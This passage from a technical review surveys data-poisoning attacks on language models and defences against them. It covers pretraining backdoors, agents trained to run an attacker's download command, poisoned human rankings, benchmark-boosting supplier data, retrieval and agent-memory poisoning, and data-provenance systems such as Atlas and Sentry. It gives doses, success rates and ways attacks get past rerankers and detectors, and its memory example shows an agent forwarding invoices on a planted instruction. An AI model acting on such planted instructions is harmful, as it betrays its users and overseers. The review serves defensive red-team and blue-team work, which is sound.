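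Other backdoors hardly fade. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned models that reason step by step before answering. For one of them, further clean fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 81% to 80%. A red team therefore has to measure persistence for each behaviour and training process, and take its final measurement on the model the developer would release.

### Beliefs without a trigger

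Graf and colleagues took this further step for the kind of text a propagandist might post. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They wrote 60 texts by hand for each of three rivalries, using 40 as poison and keeping 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model gave to a statement praising the favoured company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped. A model without a preference would score about 50%.

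Clean models scored between 52% and 55%. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, scores rose to between 71% and 74%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples. The smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, while the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept only 2.6 of 19. In the most natural-looking format, which had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant" and which a filter was least likely to flag, the effect on the largest model disappeared entirely.

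Graf and colleagues set their doses as shares, so the larger models also received more poison. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to work out how much:

| Model size | Poison share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
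| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens produced similar shifts, even though their share of the training data differed tenfold. At the same share of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. These results, measured before fine-tuning, fit the number of poisoned tokens better than the share, although the paper does not present them this way. The comparison is confounded because model size changes along with the amount of data, and larger models may learn more from each example.

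### Actions that survive agent training

These beliefs faded under the fine-tuning that developers do anyway, especially in larger models, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found that a different planted behaviour survived it. The paper studied agents, which are models that act on a computer by issuing commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from an address the attacker controls.

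They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Every later stage used clean data and followed Olmo 3's fine-tuning steps, adapted to command-line tasks. They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

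They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were fake conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical documents and stated the connection between trigger and command as fact.

For each test prompt, the researchers let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. After all the clean training, the documents that stated the connection as a fact gave these success rates:

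| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The imitation conversations did much worse, at 3.2% and 0% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned response pattern but does not correct a false fact that the model can draw on later. The file-path trigger worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poison.

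Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success, but it produces higher figures than a single try would. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per try, and 10.5% to about a third of a percent. Prompts surely vary in vulnerability, so the true averages per try are higher.

Control models trained without poison never issued the command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

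However, the dose was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Getting that many into a dataset through web comments would take over 12 million comments at the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses of the rare-string trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but at a dose 20 times larger (0.01%), it did so on only 0.8%. The researchers attributed this reversal to noise, since they trained just one model at each of these doses. The low-dose result shows that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but it is too weak a result to establish a threshold.

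It is not clear why the action persisted in larger models when the beliefs faded. The variety of the poison may be one reason. Hu and colleagues spread theirs over 10,000 topics and dozens of writing styles, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 texts per rivalry. A trigger may also help a behaviour persist, because clean fine-tuning examples rarely contain the trigger and so give the model little chance to unlearn its response. Separating these explanations would require putting both kinds of poison through the same training process.

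### What theory predicts

A theory that related dose to effect would let red teams estimate results for models they cannot afford to train. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer one for a different effect: how much poison harms a model's performance on clean text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using larger doses than a stealthy attacker would, and compared each with a matched clean model. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

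Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was usually not a whole number. This is surprising, because a should equal 2 if clean training has brought the model to a smooth minimum of its error on clean text. A small share of poison moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. The error is nearly flat around the minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance.

To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues use a simpler system, linear regression, in which a few rare clean examples carry extremely large values. The learner limits the influence of each example. A high limit preserves more information from the rare clean examples but also gives poison more influence, so the best limit depends on ε. If the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q), the damage at the best limit follows one of two laws:

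- When clean data is scarce relative to the number of parameters, damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)).
- When clean data is ample, it grows as ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of only 10 if clean data is scarce, but by a factor of 100 if it is ample. In the smooth valley, the same cut would reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000. Scarce clean data makes the cut less effective because one poisoned example can determine what the model learns about a feature, so a lower share only reduces the number of features affected. When clean data is ample, every feature gets a few poisoned examples and many clean ones that offset them.

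Simulations of the regression model matched these laws. Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis. It assumes that training behaves simply near its end, that the length of training acts like the limit on influence, and that training happens to be about the right length for the law to appear. On these assumptions, the exponent should start near 1 and rise during training in larger models, and fall towards 0 in smaller ones. The theory does not predict attack success, so it cannot be used to estimate how many documents a backdoor needs.

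In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse how strong a backdoor trigger must be when an attacker poisons a share π of one class in the training data. Their model is a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. If the neuron can only weigh the features it is given, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4). If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much data, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

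The same advantage appeared in experiments with networks that learn features, on three standard sets of small images. The calculation assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the learned feature lines up perfectly with the trigger, but in simulations of ordinary training it lined up only partly. The theory helps to explain why the attack weakens so little as the poisoned share shrinks. It does not predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples is always enough, because the trigger still has to become slightly stronger as the dataset grows.

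Adding more poisoned data can also weaken an attack. In a related mathematical model, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that a larger poisoned share strengthens the learned response to a weak trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one. A red team that tests only the largest share could therefore miss the most effective one.

### Number or share?

Many poisoning experiments cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters, because they change both at once. *Thought-Transfer* reports that attack success rose from 0% to over 80% as the poisoned share reached 2%, but if the dataset stays the same size, a larger share also means more poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues used the same number and share for all three model sizes, so their results show only an effect of model size. To separate number from share, an experimenter has to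 keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and change the amount of clean data.

Souly and colleagues did this in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and their results are the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), which examines backdoors in fine-tuning, also says that small counts often determine whether an attack succeeds. The main evidence on the other side comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, the same proportion.

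The two findings are compatible if the effect of poisoned data depends on how much clean data counteracts it. Clean text never shows what should follow a rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to change the model's response to that trigger. Draganov and colleagues used no trigger and instead planted a general liking for a person, country or religion by slightly slanting answers to everyday questions. Every clean answer to a question of that kind moves the model back towards normal, so the outcome depends on the balance between clean and poisoned answers.

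This explanation fits the scarce and ample cases in the regression model, but nobody has tested it directly. It is harder to reconcile with the results of Graf and colleagues, who planted beliefs that had no trigger but still seemed to depend on the number of poisoned tokens. Perhaps ordinary web text compares Citroën with Renault so rarely that it barely competes with the poisoned text. A red team could test this by planting one belief about a subject that is rare in the clean data and another about a subject that is common there, then doubling the clean data while keeping the poison fixed.

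Until someone shows that a growing dataset dilutes backdoors with rare triggers, a blue team has to limit the number of poisoned documents that get through. If 5,000 reach a filter and 250 are enough to plant a backdoor, the filter has to catch more than 95% of them, whether the rest of the dataset contains a billion documents or ten billion.

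## Testing fine-tuning data, human feedback and retrieval stores

The data that reaches a model after pretraining needs separate tests because there is much less of it and different people control it. One public dataset of human rankings contains about 42,500 comparisons, while Olmo 3's pretraining mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents. A few records can therefore have a large effect. In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, about 20 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor that worked half the time. The model also gets less training on clean data after these stages, so a planted behaviour has fewer chances to fade.

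An attacker who targets these datasets is likely to be someone whose data the system routinely accepts, such as a contractor who ranks answers, a customer who uploads training examples, a supplier who sells or publishes a dataset, or the author of a document that the system retrieves. A red team should take on one of these roles, with the same permissions, and measure how much damage that person could do. A stranger who posts comments on websites is a less likely attacker because they usually can't reach these datasets.

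### Human rankings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who writes prompts and ranks the answers. The annotator adds a trigger word to requests for harmful content and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, the finished model complies with any harmful request that contains the trigger, even on topics the annotator never wrote about.

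Researchers altered between 0.5% and 10% of a public dataset from Anthropic and trained reward models based on Meta's Llama 2. With 212 altered comparisons (0.5%), the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 43%, so it preferred the harmful answer more than half the time. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong.

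The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the annotator had altered about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. In the second stage of RLHF, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker's prompts are still present at this stage, but the attacker can no longer supply a harmful answer, and the reward model can't reward one until the language model happens to write it.

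A red team that tests only the reward model would therefore underestimate the amount of poisoned data needed by a factor of ten. Rando and Tramèr tested the finished model on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored its answers with a clean reward model. They deleted the trigger before scoring so that only the answers could affect the scores.

The 5% figure depends on the set-up. When the language model trained on the prompts twice, 3% was enough. It was also enough when the annotator altered only prompts about murder, although that backdoor hardly spread to other topics. The researchers assumed that nobody checked the rankings and that one person both wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Giving those jobs to different people would make the attack harder. But a real attack could also be easier than the experiment, because the researchers had to reuse old comparisons, while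 a real annotator could write prompts to suit the model under attack.

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), used in training Olmo 3, trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. This removes the stage that weakened the attack. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier research in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and other research in which models were manipulated by flipping 0.3% of the labels. These experiments used different attacks and models, so the comparison with 5% is only rough.

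*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that flipping labels requires no new records, so a count of the data would show nothing unusual. It also relies on a property of DPO that helps both teams. For each pair, DPO calculates a margin m, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Flipping the label replaces m with −m, which changes the pair's gradient (the correction it contributes to training) by

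σ(m)∇m + σ(−m)∇m = ∇m

because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. The change is the same however strongly the model already prefers either answer. In simple models where ∇m is constant, an attacker can work out before training which flips would have the most influence. A blue team can do the same calculation and have a second person check those pairs.

Deciding whether a flipped label is malicious is harder. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that honest annotators also make mistakes and differ systematically from one another. Searching the prompts for harmful content doesn't help, because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse them.

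A blue team can't rely on finding one odd trigger word. *GREAT* (2025) studied RLHF backdoors that respond to a whole class of emotional language, including triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data. The risk remains when developers replace the reward model with automatic checks of the answers, as they do for mathematics and code. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports planting a backdoor by adding a small amount of poisoned data to that kind of training.

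### Data from suppliers and other models

An attacker who supplies data has an advantage over other attackers, because the developer wants the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested datasets that plant a backdoor and also raise the model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A developer who sees the higher score has a reason to keep the dataset.

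The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks. In one, the model classified the sentiment of tweets, and the backdoor made it label any tweet about AI as negative. In another, the backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. Between 2% and 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and an attacker who controls the whole dataset can easily poison that much. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100%.

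In some scenarios, the supplier poisoned the benchmark's own test questions. The developer then had a language model write new training examples from these questions and removed any that were too similar to the originals. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. In the web-comment tests by Graf and colleagues, by contrast, rewriting removed most triggers. A likely reason is that two of the three BenchDoor tasks used a topic as the trigger, and a topic survives rewording better than a particular phrase.

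This kind of test needs a fair baseline for both the attack success rate and the benchmark gain. The model may already refuse some requests about self-harm before it is trained on poisoned data, so Wu and colleagues also report how much the attack success rate rose from that starting point. For two of the three tasks, they measured the benchmark gain against the same model before fine-tuning, but clean data for the same task would probably have raised the score as well. Their result shows that the poisoned dataset would tempt a buyer who compares scores before and after fine-tuning, but not that it would outperform a clean dataset.

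When another model generates the data, whoever controls that model or its instructions is also a data supplier. Draganov and colleagues found that a model can pass on a bias through answers that look ordinary, so reading the output may not be enough to catch a problem. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models also need to audit those jobs, because the customer chooses the data.

### Retrieval stores

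A document in a retrieval store affects an answer only if the system selects it for the user's question and the model then believes it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed an attack around these two conditions. Each planted text had one part that resembled the target question, to get it retrieved, and another that supported a false answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, five planted texts per question changed 97% of the answers, even though the store contained nearly 2.7 million clean texts. The attacker could not see the store or query the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts to one per question.

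Both attacks are less effective against the kind of system that companies deploy. After the first search, many systems use a reranker, a slower model that reads each candidate alongside the question and keeps the best few. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reranker trained only on ordinary documents. The reranker reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of one version of the single-text attack from 85.8% to 3.0%. Accuracy without an attack improved slightly. However, when Yang and colleagues designed texts to get past the reranker, a single text was again effective.

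Systems also cut documents into chunks before storing them, which can separate the part of a planted document that matches the search from the part that contains the false claim. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question its best chunk kept. For three existing attacks, the median was between 30% and 34% at the smallest chunk size, and they estimate that a chunk needs about 70% to get past a reranker reliably. An attack that accounted for chunking kept 81%. A red team that uses an old attack on a modern system may therefore mistake the attack's failure for evidence that the system is safe.

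Some other settings mostly affect whether poisoned text is retrieved, and others mostly affect whether it changes the answer. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations. Fetching five passages instead of two raised the chance of retrieving poison by about 9 percentage points, and following links between related documents lowered it by 17 points compared with keyword search. The choice of language model mainly affected whether the poison changed the answer. Adding a second, clean copy of the database reduced the poison's influence, while poisoning both copies increased it.

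Measuring the two probabilities separately also shows where a defence is working. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), rival attacks often put poison at the top of the search results more reliably than the paper's own attack, but changed fewer answers. A planted document can also do harm by pushing legitimate evidence out of the results, even if the model ignores its claim. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines this effect, which a test of the final answer alone could miss.

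How a team scores answers can also change the result. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran each question four times, once for each combination of clean or poisoned documents, with or without a defence. With one poisoned passage per question and no defence, 60 of 100 answers contained the attacker's answer. A language model used as a judge classified only 35 of them as endorsing it.

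The difference was larger with a defence called TrustRAG. The attacker's answer still appeared in 60 responses, so judged by a simple text search, the defence seemed to have no effect, but only 11 responses endorsed the answer. Many of the others mentioned the false claim to question it. Instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector based on retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 bad answers with one poisoned passage, but none with five. The system retrieved only five passages, so poisoned ones could fill the context and leave the detector no normal passages for comparison. Blue teams should therefore test a detector with different numbers of poisoned passages before relying on its detection rate.

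Published success rates vary widely. *RAGuard* (2026) measured only 3% to 10% on undefended systems of one type, though some of its conditions had as few as 33 questions to attack. An organisation can learn little about its own risk from this range or the 97%, so it needs to test its own store, chunk size, reranker and model.

### An agent's saved memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or lessons from an earlier task. This memory is a retrieval store that the agent writes to. An attacker can poison it without direct access by showing the agent something it will save. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who says memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

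Suppose an email falsely states that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the instruction as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email is gone. The saved note can also omit information that would have raised suspicion, such as who made the claim. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a payment instruction is valid only until June 30, but the agent's note omits the date, so the instruction becomes permanent.

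*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed single poisoned messages through five memory systems. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna received each message during its first task, and everything it received afterward was clean.

| Memory system | Stored at least part of the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Runs with at least one later success |
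|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

The product rule for retrieval applies here too. Graphiti stored almost every message but retrieved poison for only a third of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, for an overall attack success rate of 7.8%. Loading memory automatically removes the protection that failed retrieval provides. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that Hermes, an agent that loads its saved memory at the start of every session, was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when it decides to.

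Poison can also spread within the memory. When an agent acts on a planted instruction and saves a record of the task, the record may repeat the instruction. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained poison included these later copies, which would have remained if only the original entry had been deleted.

Tests that start with an empty memory probably overstate the risk. In longer and more varied runs, *MemoryDojo* first filled the agent's memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. The agent then carried out the attack in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never when it used Letta. With Memora, though, 45% of runs still included at least one successful attack.

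Rates are higher in other tests, partly because those tests make the attack easier. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), planted rules changed 59% to 76% of later decisions, but this range covers only cases in which the agent had already saved the rule, after being asked to adopt a working convention as part of a task. In 56% of eligible cases, the agent used the attacker's choice, such as the wrong recipient for a reimbursement, and completed the task with no visible irregularity. Monitoring for crashes or incomplete work would miss these failures.

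Chen and colleagues also tested removal, in 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. They then asked each agent to clean its memory, without telling it which entry was bad. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but did so without losing legitimate memories in only 56.1%. With the A-MEM memory system, the second figure ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent software and model, so choosing a memory system by its average score could be a mistake. An administrator who already knew which entry to delete should do better than the agents did.

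### How the stages compare

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Dose that worked in tests | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Ability to publish on the web | 250 documents for gibberish, about 500,000 for a planted command | Can survive clean fine-tuning | Retrain from before the poison |
| Human rankings | A job as an annotator | 0.5% for a reward model, about 5% for the final model | Until retraining, unless later training weakens it | Correct the rankings and repeat that stage |
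| Supplier data | Control of a dataset the developer wants | 2% to 10% of the dataset | Until retraining, unless later training weakens it | Drop the dataset and repeat fine-tuning |
| Retrieval store | Ability to add or edit a document | One to five texts per question | As long as the text stays in the store | Delete the text |
| Agent memory | Ability to show the agent a message | One message | Across sessions, sometimes through copies | Delete the entry and its copies, but keep good memories |

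Five texts planted in a retrieval store change the answer to one question, while a universal backdoor from poisoned rankings works for any harmful request. An attacker who wants a broad effect on a retrieval system has to plant texts for many questions, which gives the blue team more chances to notice the attack.

The timing of a test matters most for data that trains the model. Hu and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoor after every training stage. It rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so a red team that tested only the pretrained model would have missed it. With the file-path trigger, the largest model was almost as vulnerable after the first round of clean fine-tuning as at the end of training.

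Removing poisoned data from a retrieval store or memory is quick only if the data has not spread. If an agent has saved an answer based on a planted document, or a developer has trained a model on logs of the agent's conversations, deleting the document will not remove the false claim from the memory or the model.

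## Recording and verifying where data came from

To remove planted data, a blue team has to find the other data from the same source and every dataset and model that used any of it. This requires a provenance record that the team can verify hasn't been altered. Cryptography can reveal alterations to the record, but it can't establish whether the data was sound in the first place.

### The parts of a provenance system

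A cryptographic hash function turns a record, such as the text of a web page, into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has the original hash can therefore check later whether the text is still identical.

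A Merkle tree condenses the hashes of a million records into one. The builder hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, changes if any record changes.

The tree also makes it cheap to prove that a record belongs to the dataset. The prover supplies the record and, for each level of the tree, the hash that was paired with the record's own branch. The verifier starts with x₀ = H(record) and computes

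xₖ₊₁ = H(xₖ ‖ sₖ)

where H is the hash function, sₖ is the partner at level k, and ‖ joins the two strings (in the opposite order if the partner is on the left). If the final result equals the published root, the record is in the dataset. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, a dataset of n records needs log₂ n partner hashes. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 hashes (640 bytes) prove membership among about a million records. The 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would need only 32.

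The builder decides what each hash covers. For an audio dataset, *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) combines each sample's identifier and label with the hashes of its files. Flipping a label then changes the root even if the audio stays the same, and the training program does not start. The same method would detect labels flipped in a stored set of human rankings, but not false rankings that an annotator originally entered.

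Next, the builder signs the root with a private key. This one signature covers every record beneath the root, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual standard of security, which is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new one.

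The dataset changes at every later step, so each step needs an attestation, a signed statement of which inputs it used and which outputs it produced. A quality filter's attestation would contain the root of the input data, a hash of the filter's code and settings, and the root of the output. If each attestation also includes a hash of the one before it, a verifier can follow the chain from the training set back to the crawl.

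However, an operator can sign a false attestation. One remedy is for someone else to rerun the step and compare the roots, but this takes as much computation as the original step, and it fails if the output varies slightly between runs, as it often does when a language model rewrites text. *OVIG* (2026) adapts this remedy to training. The trainer commits in advance to the roots of the dataset and the starting model, and to the rules that fix the order of the batches, so that a committee can replay parts of the run. The other remedy is to run the step on trusted hardware that attests to the software running on it.

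The builder also publishes the roots and attestations in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but exposes any change to old ones. A builder who later finds an embarrassing record therefore can't pass off a new root as the original. The log does not have to reveal the data. An outsider could work out a very short record, such as a yes-or-no label, by hashing both possibilities, but the builder can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

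| Part | What a successful check proves | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The data is identical to what someone hashed earlier | Whoever supplied the earlier hash |
| Merkle tree | A record belongs to the dataset with this root | Whoever chose the records and built the tree |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved this root | The key's holder, and the authority that links the key to a name |
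| Attestation | Someone vouched for these inputs, this code and these outputs | The operator of the step, or the maker of the trusted hardware |
| Public log | A statement existed by a certain time and nobody has changed it since | The log's operator to show everyone the same log, and outsiders to watch it |

Proving that a record is in the dataset does not prove that a model was trained on it, and a plain Merkle tree has no short proof that a record is absent. *Training Witnesses* (2026) develops a method for showing both that a trainer used certain data and did not use other data.

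The chain also has a weak point early in the pipeline. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no AI pipeline that an outsider could verify from end to end, and they single out the step from raw material to training set as one that current pipelines cannot fully verify. During this step, a text extractor merges a stranger's comment with the article above it.

### A listed link that changes

Suppose someone compiles a dataset of links to images and publishes a hash of each image alongside its link. One link leads to a photograph of a brake caliper on a cycling site. A year later the site's domain expires, and a new owner replaces the photograph, as in the expired-domain attack. Anyone who then downloads the image and computes its hash finds that it doesn't match the published one and discards the file, so the attack fails without anyone having to inspect the image.

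The check would also have rejected the photograph if its original owner had compressed it to make the page load faster. It would have accepted a malicious picture that was already on the page when the dataset's compiler recorded the first hash, because the hashes would match.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the list has a million links. Since publication, site owners have changed 50,000 of the images for harmless reasons, and an attacker has replaced 100. Another 100 were malicious from the start. The check rejects 50,100 images, of which about one in 500 is malicious. Its detection rate is 50% and its false positive rate is 5%. A developer with plenty of images may accept losing 5% of them, but the rejections are almost useless as a warning that an attack is under way, and they become even less useful as the list ages and more images change.

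The compiler can revisit the links and publish new hashes, but someone then has to judge whether each changed image is safe. Each refresh also gives an attacker another chance to put a malicious image in place before the compiler hashes it.

The problem is worse for text, which people edit constantly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a trivial change of wording produces a completely different hash even if the meaning is identical, and suggests that cryptographic checks may suit metadata such as training timestamps better than the text itself. C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of media, allows looser matching with fingerprints or invisible watermarks that survive a change of format. But correcting a sentence on the brake page is as small an edit as falsifying one, so a fingerprint loose enough to allow the correction would probably also allow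 the falsification.

Some cameras sign each photograph as they take it, but the signature stops matching once anyone crops or resizes the image. Editing software can sign the new version. As Balan and colleagues note, though, the viewer then has to trust the software, and an attacker who compromised it could sign anything.

### Atlas

*Atlas*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs (2025), describes a prototype that combines hashes, signatures, attestations and a public log. It is meant for developers who rent computing power from a cloud provider and get data and models from public hubs. In the paper's threat model, the provider may poison a dataset while processing it, a hub may serve a file that doesn't match its signature, and the producer of a dataset or model may lie about what went into it.

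Atlas installs a program called an attestation client alongside each pipeline on the provider's machines. The system has four components:

- **Measurements.** The client hashes every file that enters or leaves the pipeline.
- **Transformation attestations.** The client records what the pipeline did to the files, including preprocessing steps and training settings, and signs this record together with the hashes.
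- **Provenance chains.** Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data.
- **A transparency log.** An append-only Merkle tree holds the attestations and the "golden values", the hashes that approved files and software should have.

Whenever a pipeline takes in a file, a verification service first checks that the expected party signed it and that its hash matches the golden value. It then checks that the recorded software and operations match what was expected. Finally, it follows the provenance chain as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

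This would all be of little use if the provider could tamper with the client, so Atlas runs the pipeline in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The prototype uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, which isolate a whole virtual machine. The hardware measures the software inside, and the client checks those measurements before work begins. The measurements would change if the provider swapped in a different filtering program. The client signs the results with a key generated in the protected environment.

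The verifier then has to trust the processor instead of the cloud provider. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the transparency service and the verifiers are honest, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Excluding physical attacks leaves a serious gap, because the cloud provider they distrust houses the machines. To make the prototype easier to build, they ran its verification service inside the client's own container, but a customer who distrusts the provider would want that check to run elsewhere.

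They tried Atlas on two jobs. The first was fine-tuning BERT, a small and widely used language model, and Atlas recorded every stage from the pretrained model to deployment. The second was fine-tuning a BGE reranker on Intel Xeon processors. Each training example held a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one, and Atlas tracked versions of the reranker built on two base models.

Training took less than 8% longer in every test, and in the BERT job most of the extra time was spent producing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to 50%. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary, though they cite earlier work that also measured overhead below 10% for models like Llama 2 in trusted environments.

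For Olmo 3's $2.75 million training run, 8% would come to about $220,000, but the percentage may not hold at that scale. Olmo 3 was trained on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues list limited attestation support for such chips as a current obstacle. They also leave coordinating trusted environments across many machines to future work. They argue from the design that Atlas would expose tampering, but they did not test its security in the case studies and report no attempt to attack it. A red team could start by altering a dataset between two steps, or by skipping a filter and presenting the old attestation.

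### Checking data as it loads

A dataset can pass every check when it arrives and still change on the developer's own disk before training starts. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, mention a ByteDance intern who sabotaged internal models, and they argue that developers should ideally verify data and models every time they use them. However, this can be slow. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards, takes an ordinary processor up to 26 seconds.

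Sentry does the hashing on the graphics processor, where the data has to go anyway. For models it can use a Merkle tree, but training data presents an extra difficulty because developers shuffle it and mix records from several suppliers, each with its own signature. Sentry therefore uses a lattice hash for datasets, which adds the hashes of the records together:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

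Here h is a hash function whose output the system treats as a list of numbers, and q is a fixed limit at which each number wraps round to zero. The order of addition doesn't matter, so Sentry can keep a running total for each supplier as shuffled batches arrive, then compare the totals with the signed ones. If a supplier withdraws a record, it only has to subtract that record's hash.

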